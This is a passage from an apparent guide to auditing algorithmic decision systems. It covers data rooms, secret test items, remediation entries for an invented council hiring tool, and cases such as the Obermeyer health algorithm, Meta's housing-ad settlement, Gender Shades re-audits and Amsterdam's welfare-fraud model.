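Job applications contain personal details, so the council can't post them online, but some checks don't require them. Anyone can recalculate an impact ratio and its confidence interval from the sizes of the two groups and the number of people the tool selected from each. Auditors should merge or withhold very small groups, because a row with one person reveals that person's result.

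A protected data room allows more thorough checks. Approved researchers can analyse the records on a secure system but can't take copies away. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* describes a mixed approach. The research team published the videos' identification numbers and stored its software's labels on secured servers for approved researchers. One of its concerns was wrongly branding video creators as conspiracy theorists.

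When auditors publish only identification numbers, other researchers cannot look up videos that have since disappeared. The team could retrieve details for 15,837 of its 17,405 videos, or 91%. The missing 9% may include many that YouTube removed for misinformation, which would bias a later analysis.

A data room also prevents fully open criticism, because whoever runs it can turn people away. The audited organisation shouldn't decide who gets in. A university or national archive could run the room, publish its admission rules and list the applications it refuses.

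Another option is synthetic data, which are artificial records with statistical patterns similar to those in the real data. Outsiders can use them to run the code and find programming errors, but not to confirm the audit's result. Synthetic data may also lose patterns among small groups, which are often the focus of a fairness audit.

Simulated users are a related way to avoid exposing real ones. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on records of how real people used short-video platforms, then observed the recommendations the agents received. The range of videos narrowed as the agents kept watching. The researchers released their dataset and code, so others can repeat the audit without recruiting users. But someone still had to collect the original records, and the agents may not behave like people whose habits those records don't include.

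Trade secrets are usually a weaker reason for withholding a method. The council's auditors wrote the test résumés, chose the settings and counted the results, so they can publish all of this without revealing how the vendor's model works. When the evidence is confidential, auditors can describe what they removed, as the investigators at OpenAI did, or ask a second auditor to check the evidence under the same restrictions. That check is useful, but the public still can't examine the evidence.

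### Retired versions and published tests

A developer may withdraw a model soon after auditors test it, which makes an exact repeat of the audit impossible. Auditors should save every input and output with its date and the model's full version name. Other people can then reproduce the analysis and check the reasoning, though they can't run new tests on the old model. The contract could also require the developer to keep the audited version available to auditors for a year, though the developer would then have to store and secure it.

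Auditors can run the saved inputs through each new version of a model. If the settings are the same but the answers differ, the cause is more likely to be the model than the test. Platform audits are harder to compare because the content changes too. The KInIT researchers therefore want auditors to publish the items their bots received. If YouTube still hosts the videos it recommended in 2019 but now recommends other videos from that period, a change in the algorithm becomes a more plausible explanation.

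Publishing a test creates another problem, since the developer can train the next version to pass it. If the test covers most of the situations that matter, a system that learns to pass it has improved. But the developer may fix the published examples and little else.

Auditors can guard against developers tuning a system to the published test items by keeping some items secret. Suppose they write 1,000 questions for a chatbot, publish 800 chosen at random and keep 200 secret. If the next version answers 95% of the published questions acceptably but only 80% of the secret ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the published set. With only five secret questions, a single bad answer would lower the score to 80%, which could easily be chance.

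Readers can't inspect the secret questions, so a badly worded one may go unnoticed. Auditors can let an independent reviewer see the questions. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate and that changes if someone edits it. When the auditors release the questions, readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones. The developer may also record the questions when the auditors send them to its servers, so auditors should replace secret questions after using them unless they can run the model on their own computers.

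The auditors could instead publish the rule that generates the inputs and create new inputs for each audit. For the council's tool, they could publish the résumé templates and draw fresh names and work histories every time. Others can then repeat the method without knowing the next set of inputs. But a vendor can still tune its tool to the templates, so the auditors would need to change those occasionally too.

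With delayed release, the auditors publish the findings immediately but keep the whole test secret for a fixed period, such as until the re-audit. During that period, rejected applicants who want to challenge a decision would have the findings but not the evidence behind them. The auditors should announce the release date in the report and let a court or regulator see the inputs sooner.

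## Turning findings into repairs

Once auditors have reported their results, someone has to act on them. A recommendation that the council "address age disparities" leaves open who should act, by when, and how anyone will know whether it worked. Auditors can settle this by writing a remediation entry for each finding, which the organisation then accepts, amends or rejects in writing. This one is for the council's applicant-scoring tool, and its figures are invented:

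| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Version 3.2 marked 54 of 240 qualified applicants aged 55 and over as unsuitable (22.5%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 28%). The limit is 10%. For younger qualified applicants it was 106 of 1,760 (6%). |
| Severity | High. People lost the chance of a job and had no way of finding out why. |
| Cause | Probably a penalty for breaks in employment. We submitted 200 pairs of résumés that differed only in a two-year break. The tool marked 71 of those with a break as unsuitable, and 9 of those without. The vendor refused access to the model's weights, so we can't rule out other causes. |
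| Owner | Maria Lind, head of recruitment, who has the authority to suspend the tool. |
| Immediate action | Recruiters stop using the scores by 9 April 2027. |
| Repair | The vendor supplies a version that ignores breaks in employment by 30 September 2027, or the council ends the contract. |
| Past decisions | By 31 May 2027, recruiters reread the applications of all 160 qualified people whom the tool marked as unsuitable. They offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy to anyone they did not invite. |
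| Test of success | Among 240 new qualified applicants aged 55 and over, the repaired version marks no more than 14 as unsuitable. The rates for women and for all applicants stay within the 10% limit. |
| Response | The council's chief executive accepted this entry on 2 April 2027. |

Across all ages, the tool wrongly marked 160 of 2,000 qualified people (8%) as unsuitable. The council could have read that overall rate as a pass, so the entry has to specify the group.

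The auditors are sure of the disparity but less sure of its cause, so they test how many qualified older people the new version rejects. The vendor could remove employment breaks from the model without solving the problem. The auditors set the limit at 14 rejections out of 240 because the whole 95% interval then lies below 10%. A limit of 24 would be exactly 10%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 14%.

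The owner should be one person with the power to act. A data scientist can't suspend a tool that the recruitment department runs, and it is hard to hold a committee to a deadline. If the council rejects an entry, the auditors should publish the council's reasons beside the finding.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Organisations often choose the cheapest remedy, which may not address the cause.

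| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction target | The system accurately predicts the wrong thing | Poor data on the new target |
| Change the data | Records omit some people or describe them wrongly | A bad target |
| Change the threshold | The scores are sound, but the cut-off is too strict or too lenient | Scores that rank people in the wrong order |
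| Change the human procedure | Staff accept bad outputs or ignore good ones | Faults that staff can't see |
| Restrict use | The system works for some cases and fails for others | Errors in the cases that remain |
| Withdraw the system | Its purpose is unacceptable, or no repair meets the criterion | Faults in whatever replaces it |
| Reopen past decisions and compensate people | The system has already harmed people | The system itself |

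A new threshold is usually the quickest repair. In the invented city with the welfare-fraud score, the tool flagged 12% of honest applicants born abroad and 6% of other honest applicants. A higher threshold might halve both rates, to 6% and 3%. Fewer honest people would be investigated, but those born abroad would still be twice as likely to be, and the city would miss more false applications. Separate thresholds could equalise the rates, but treating people differently because of where they were born may be illegal. US law, for example, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in hiring tests.

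Restricting use would have suited the DNA laboratories, which could have kept their software for the sample types it handled well. Withdrawal makes more sense when people object to what the system is for. Birhane and colleagues report, for example, that Foxglove's legal work contributed to the UK Home Office's decision to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

Most repairs only help future applicants. Organisations tend to overlook the people the system has already assessed, so every entry should have a line stating whether any past decisions need reopening, even if none do.

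### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The health-care algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for medical need shows how much repair depends on finding the cause of a bias. US health systems use it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Unusually, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, prediction target and scores, and to the patients' later outcomes.

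The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, although the algorithm did not use race. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, and was about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

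Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care Black patients receive. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore rank them below White patients who are no sicker. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this ranking, because it would only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

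The researchers estimated the size of the gap with a simulation. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two patients were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe this rise as the effect of using a closer measure of need, but no prediction model produced it. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital can't know in advance. To see what a repair might achieve, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. These are the results for patients in the top 3% of scores:

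| What the model predicted | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the simulation suggests a much larger increase. The new model was also worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money has a reason to keep the old model.

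Human review did much less to correct the bias. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. An organisation that offers human review as the remedy for a biased score should have to show that the reviewers correct the bias.

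Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports this as an 84% reduction in bias.

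The 84% figure comes from a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more patients got help. The new target is also imperfect, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so the records may still understate their needs.

### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

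Obermeyer and colleagues relied on the developer's cooperation, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, had to change its system under a court-approved settlement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the department objected to three practices: letting advertisers target people by protected traits such as race and sex, offering a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and using protected traits in algorithms that helped decide who in the chosen audience saw an advertisement.

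Meta settled immediately and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act but a trivial sum for the company. It also stopped using the lookalike tool for housing advertisements and agreed to build a new delivery system. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for the system, and the Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

The targets limit an advertisement's "variance", which compares the people who could have seen it with those who did. Let *e* be a group's share of all the advertising shown to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days, and *d* its share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. Then:

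Variance = ½ × Σ |*e* − *d*|

The sum runs over all the groups. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the advertisement's showings and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. One in ten showings would have to move from women to men to remove the gap. Users report their own sex, while Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

The new Variance Reduction System measures this gap while an advertisement is running. Meta sells each showing by auction, and the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

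The table shows the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within each limit, and the share that did. It covers advertisements that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

| Limit on variance | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
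| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from Guidehouse, an outside consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had already compiled for each advertisement, which makes it less impressive that every figure it calculated in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) matches Meta's own to the first decimal place.

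Guidehouse also ran artificial data through Meta's calculations, which is a better check. Meta adds random noise to its race estimates to protect privacy. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), this noise cut the share of artificial advertisements within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The noise therefore made the results look worse, when it might have made them look better than they were.

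### What the targets missed

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help by buying advertisements. They ran each one twice, first labelled as a housing advertisement to switch the system on, then without the label. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so the researchers advertised other products and services, such as hair care, golf and university courses.

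The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 comparisons by race, it brought variance from above 10% to below 10%. But across all 36 comparisons by race or sex, the labelled advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less, which is called levelling down because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

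The loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* used the average results of its own labelled advertisements as the baseline, because the researchers had no access to Meta's eligible shares. Comparing the system's results with their own average makes the system look more accurate than it may be. The paired advertisements also went to different audiences, where they may have faced different competition. A corrected version of the paper revised some figures for men, which did not change the conclusions.

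Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the wording of the settlement. Variance is based on showings rather than people. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by sex could be zero. The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, whether Meta shows it a thousand times or a million. Using data on about 33,000 political advertisements, the researchers calculated that a platform could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements, which made up 79% of all showings. They don't claim that Meta did this. A better test would have counted the people in each group who saw an advertisement, and required that the total not fall.

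Meta has also voluntarily applied the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets, but it had much less effect there. About 43% to 44% of the hair-product advertisement's showings went to Black users when it had a housing label, compared with 55% to 60% when it had a job or credit label, which is close to the 60% to 65% without the system. The test used a single advertisement with three audiences per label, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

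The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reports by the reviewer up to December 2024. The court's docket shows no new entries between January 2023 and November 2025, so the two sides apparently had no dispute for the judge to settle. The court's oversight was due to end in June 2026, which would remove outside pressure that never applied to the job and credit advertisements.

### Repaying Dutch students

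The settlement changed how Meta delivers advertisements but did nothing for people who had already missed seeing a home advertised, and who would be hard to identify. A Dutch case shows what is possible when an agency knows whom it has penalised.

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays a larger grant to students who don't live with their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to choose which students to check for false claims, often with a home visit. The profile scored students on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. It did not use ethnic origin, but students with a migration background were more likely to have the characteristics that raised their risk score.

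Journalists reported in 2023 that these students made up a strikingly large share of those accused, and DUO stopped using the profile. The accountancy firm PwC then investigated, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students for fines and reclaimed grants.

Repaying students as a group was sensible because the fault lay in how DUO had chosen whom to visit. A case-by-case review would have focused instead on whether each student really lived at the stated address. Repaying them as a group depended on DUO still having records of whom it had checked and fined, so organisations should keep such records even after they withdraw a system.

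### Which audits have led to change

In the Dutch case, journalists, lawyers, auditors and politicians all played a part, so it is hard to tell how much the audit achieved. Birhane and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Besides the 341 academic studies, they examined audits in six other fields and looked for changes that followed.

| Field | Changes the survey found |
|---|---|
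| Universities | Often unclear, with some media coverage and occasional changes to systems |
| Journalism | Regulatory action, lawsuits and changes to systems |
| Civil society | Court victories, moratoriums and abolished systems |
| Government | Fines and new standards |
| Companies' published audits | Changed practices and promises of further change |
| Law firms | Withdrawn systems and disclosed contracts, mainly through Foxglove |
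| Consultancies | Mostly unclear, with some influence on policy |

They judged journalism the most effective. Civil society groups often got results through the courts. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithm-based welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Academic audits also had some clear successes, including the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used set of training images. But academics rarely demanded a specific change. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm.

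The survey is useful for finding strategies to copy, but it can't show that one kind of auditor causes more change than another. The researchers searched systematically for academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and left out major journals such as *Science*, where Obermeyer and colleagues published. For journalism, they looked at two newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, which are prominent partly because their work has had results.

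Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that impact is difficult to detect and often appears years later. They used a generous definition of impact that included media coverage. Confidential audits may have led to repairs that nobody outside the company knows about. Newsrooms may choose scandals that would have led to change anyway.

HireVue's case shows how easily someone could give an audit too much credit. After ORCAA's audit, the company announced changes that included ending facial analysis. But ORCAA had not examined facial analysis, and HireVue had also faced a formal complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

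### Why organisations ignore findings

Often nobody with power over the system has to respond to an audit's findings. Birhane and colleagues note that in-house auditors may fail to persuade senior colleagues and may face retaliation if they persist. Outside auditors can publish, but companies can easily ignore those who lack a large audience or an established reputation. Vague findings make auditors even easier to ignore. Critics of the HireVue audit, for example, thought it too general to support any specific demand.

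Repairs also cost money, and the people who benefit from them rarely pay for them. A hospital that changes its prediction target may identify fewer of its high-cost patients. An agency may be unable to change software it bought, while the vendor can blame any problems on how the agency uses it.

Auditors therefore need some way to make inaction worse for a system's operator than repair. Courts and regulators can do this directly, and European law requires the largest platforms to answer their auditors' recommendations. Publicity can also work, and it seems to have worked on the face-analysis companies that auditors criticised by name. An auditor with no legal power can take findings to someone who has it, such as a regulator or a lawyer for the people harmed.

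Prosecutors can also write future audits into a settlement. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) describes a $17 billion agreement between Meta and several US states to make Facebook and Instagram less addictive to minors. The agreement provides for an independent auditor to check compliance. New Mexico had failed to obtain one in a separate court order against Meta.

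Buyers have leverage too, especially before they sign or renew a contract. The council could require its vendor to answer every finding within 30 days and withhold part of the annual fee until a repaired version passes its test. The auditors have leverage over the council. They can agree with it at the start that councillors will receive every remediation entry, with the owner's name and the deadline, before they vote on whether to keep the tool.

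## Auditing again after repairs and over time

The council's vendor has until 30 September 2027 to supply a version of the applicant-scoring tool that ignores breaks in employment. Someone then has to re-audit the tool to check whether it still rejects too many qualified people aged 55 and over. Another reason to re-audit is that a system that passed its first audit can fail later, when the developer updates it, different people apply or staff start to use it differently.

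To check a repair, auditors apply the original criterion to the new version. The council's auditors could resubmit their matched résumés on the day the new version arrives and run the 2026 applications through it the same week. But the agreed test needs 240 new qualified applicants aged 55 and over, as many as the tool scored in all of 2026, so the full check could take a year. During that time, the tool can score applications without showing recruiters the results.

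To catch change, auditors also have to look for problems that the first audit didn't find. Any of these events should trigger a re-audit:

| Trigger | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The vendor retrains the model | Every original criterion, starting with the saved inputs |
| New threshold | The council raises the pass mark | Error rates at the new mark, which auditors can calculate from saved scores |
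| New population | The council starts advertising abroad | Error rates among the new applicants |
| New use | Managers use the scores for promotions | Everything, with a new scope and new criteria |
| Complaints | Several deaf applicants report odd rejections | Matched résumés first, then real decisions |
| Elapsed time | A year passes with no known change | A fresh sample of decisions |

The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance so that auditors can respond to them. The last trigger is elapsed time, which covers changes that nobody announces. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed over five years for reasons that aren't in the records. A year is a reasonable default interval, but a system that changes every month or can cause people to lose their income needs a shorter one.

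### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known re-audit covers software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products in April and May 2017 from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a service of the Chinese company Megvii). Light-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of the two existing photo collections they examined, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker" halves.

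All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, though they were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, which a company could have advertised as good performance. *Gender Shades* also rules out poorer image quality in the African portraits as an explanation. The South African portraits were as sharp as the European ones, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on them were on darker-skinned women.

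In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and warned them that it would be published. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows how often each product got the gender wrong.

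| Company | All, 2017 | All, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

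The collection includes about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and 4 in 2018, while IBM's misclassified roughly 94 and then 46. These figures leave out faces that the software failed to detect. A re-audit should count those too, because a product could otherwise lower its error rate by skipping difficult faces.

### Did public naming cause the improvement?

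All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and their error rates fell most for the group the audit had highlighted. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is the most direct evidence that the audit influenced them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had run this test on their products in 2017. Those products might have improved just as fast from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't compare rates of improvement. Face analysis was also getting better in general, so the three companies might have released more accurate versions anyway.

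Even if the audit caused the repairs, publicity may not have been the reason. IBM released its new version 66 days after it received the results and only two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had probably started work while the findings were still private. The study can't separate the effect of being publicly named from the effect of a private warning that came with a publication date.

Amazon's later results make coincidence less likely. The 2019 follow-up named Amazon, and by that October its software had almost no accuracy gap in classifying gender on the celebrity photographs used by Raji and colleagues. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, still had a large gap. The two Amazon tests used different photographs, so its 2018 and 2019 figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Amazon was the fourth company to show this pattern after an audit named it. Microsoft's gap was also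 tiny on the celebrity photographs, so its software had not simply learned the parliamentarians' faces.

Naming companies after a private warning therefore probably speeds up repairs, though nobody can say by how much. Auditors could get a better estimate by testing a few extra companies in the first round to provide a baseline for comparison.

The researchers have since become more cautious about what such audits achieve. In 2020 Raji and colleagues objected to proposals to treat audit results as certificates of safety. They also described how a repair can itself cause harm. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, and neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to this use. An auditor who measured only the new error rates would have recorded an improvement, so re-auditors should also ask how the company achieved it.

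In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) argues that audits alone don't necessarily get the people with a stake in a system to engage with the problem. The largest changes came in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had been citing the audits for two years, but the companies acted during mass protests over racial injustice.

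### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, passed a test after its repair and then failed in use. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left nationality and gender out of its inputs. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among them.

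The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results in several forms:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
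| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at nearly twice the rate of those with a Western one. By the third measure, the false positive rate, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

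To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate.

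The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened that gap. The city hadn't looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one trait wouldn't protect people who combined several, such as women with a migration background.

In the 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry for the pilot listed equal treatment among the model's advantages, based on the earlier bias analysis. But the bias reversed in the pilot, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

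Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict, and neither shows that it did not discriminate. Openresearch Amsterdam reports that the city's evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly produced more investigations, which were barely more likely to find anything. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because the newsroom published its code and the totals the city provided.

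Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low. That would explain the extra flags but not why they fell on different groups. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but a model with the same underlying error rate for both groups would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The actual rates may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

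Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to drop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. By its own estimate, the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

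Stopping was defensible, because the city couldn't show that the model was fair and had little evidence that it was useful. But the work went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. When an organisation withdraws a system, the re-audit should cover whatever replaces it.

### Comparing one audit with the next

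Raji and Buolamwini reused the portraits, so the change in error rates had to come from the companies' software. In Amsterdam, both the model and the applicants had changed by the time of the pilot, which made the reversal hard to explain. When Lighthouse Reports asked the city to rerun the analysis, the city also couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Some of its new figures differed from the published ones by more than rounding.

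Auditors should therefore keep some tests exactly the same, with the same inputs, settings and scoring rules. They should add unseen tests each time, written to the same rules, in case the developer has tuned the system to the old ones. They also need real decisions, because neither kind of test shows how staff and applicants behave. Comparing the three can narrow down what happened:

| Repeated tests | Unseen tests | Real decisions | Likely explanation |
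|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The repair worked |
| Better | No better | No better | The developer tuned the system to the old tests |
| Better | Better | No better | The tests miss something about real applicants, or staff are misusing the scores |
| No change | No change | Worse | The applicants or the staff's habits have changed |
| Worse, with no recorded update | Worse | Worse | Someone changed the system without saying so |

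These are starting points for an investigation, and more than one explanation can be true at once.

Readers need a change log to interpret such a table correctly. The audited organisation should record the date and approver of every change to the model, its threshold, its inputs, the instructions to staff and the group of people it covers. Auditors should keep the result for every test item as well as the totals, because a tool could reject 20 qualified people in both audits but a different 20 each time.

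### False alarms in repeated tests

Testing a system repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many groups does. Suppose a tool is perfectly fair, and auditors test it every month on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A fair tool tested monthly at a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The Bonferroni correction would lower the monthly threshold to about 0.0042 and bring the yearly risk just under 5%.

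With the corrected threshold, real problems take longer to detect. The council has about 20 qualified applicants aged 55 and over each month. If the repaired tool normally rejects 5% of them, four rejections in a month would trigger an alarm at the 5% level, but the corrected threshold requires five. If the true rejection rate jumped to 20%, the correction would lower the chance of an alarm in the first month from 59% to 37%.

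A practical alternative is to test again on fresh data after the first alarm, and to act only if the second test also fails. The probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which adds up to about 3% over a year. Retesting delays action, so where a mistake could make someone lose their income, the organisation should suspend the system while it waits.

Both calculations assume a fixed number of independent tests. Monitoring with no end date needs sequential methods, which are designed to limit false alarms however long testing continues. Rolling averages violate the independence assumption because each month's figure reuses most of the previous month's data.

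Repeated audits can also produce false passes. A vendor that submits five faulty versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 23% chance of getting at least one through. Auditors should report every attempt, and test a version on new data if it passes after several failures.

### Periodic audits and continuous monitoring

If an update breaks the council's tool in February and the next yearly audit is in January, the tool could wrongly reject people for eleven months. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditing to be continuous. They treat it as a statistical problem, in which auditors set limits on unfairness or harm and keep estimating the risk that a live system has exceeded them. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, gives another reason to monitor live systems: people can only really establish discrimination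 once it has happened.

Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that the correct decision often becomes known late or never, so a monitor may not know which rejected applicants were qualified. They also note that companies have to correct live systems quickly, which can rule out full retraining. Their paper sets out a research programme, and doesn't show that continuous auditing prevents more harm than a good yearly audit.

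Galdón-Clavell also argues for continuous evaluation, because the results in Barcelona changed so much over five years. However, she found that change through a single audit of old records. Her evidence shows that auditors need data from several years and should report each year separately, but not that anyone needed to monitor the figures as they came in.

Software can track error rates, missing data and selection rates every day at little cost. It is much worse at showing whether staff trust the scores too much or how a system affects people over several years, because those questions require interviews and long-term studies. Most high-stakes systems therefore need the mixture of monitoring and audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI companies. An alarm from monitoring should trigger an early re-audit, and full audits should happen at fixed intervals even if there are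 no alarms.

Monitoring by the audited organisation can't replace an independent re-audit after a serious finding, because the organisation benefits from declaring the problem solved. IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM didn't need to falsify anything to get the lower figure, because it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

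An outside check is also necessary when the monitoring data leave out some cases, such as applications that a city never investigates because its model didn't flag them. The same applies when complaints contradict the organisation's figures, or when the organisation puts the system to a new use that its monitoring doesn't measure. People who object to the system's purpose, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, need someone outside the project to hear the objection, however low the error rates are.

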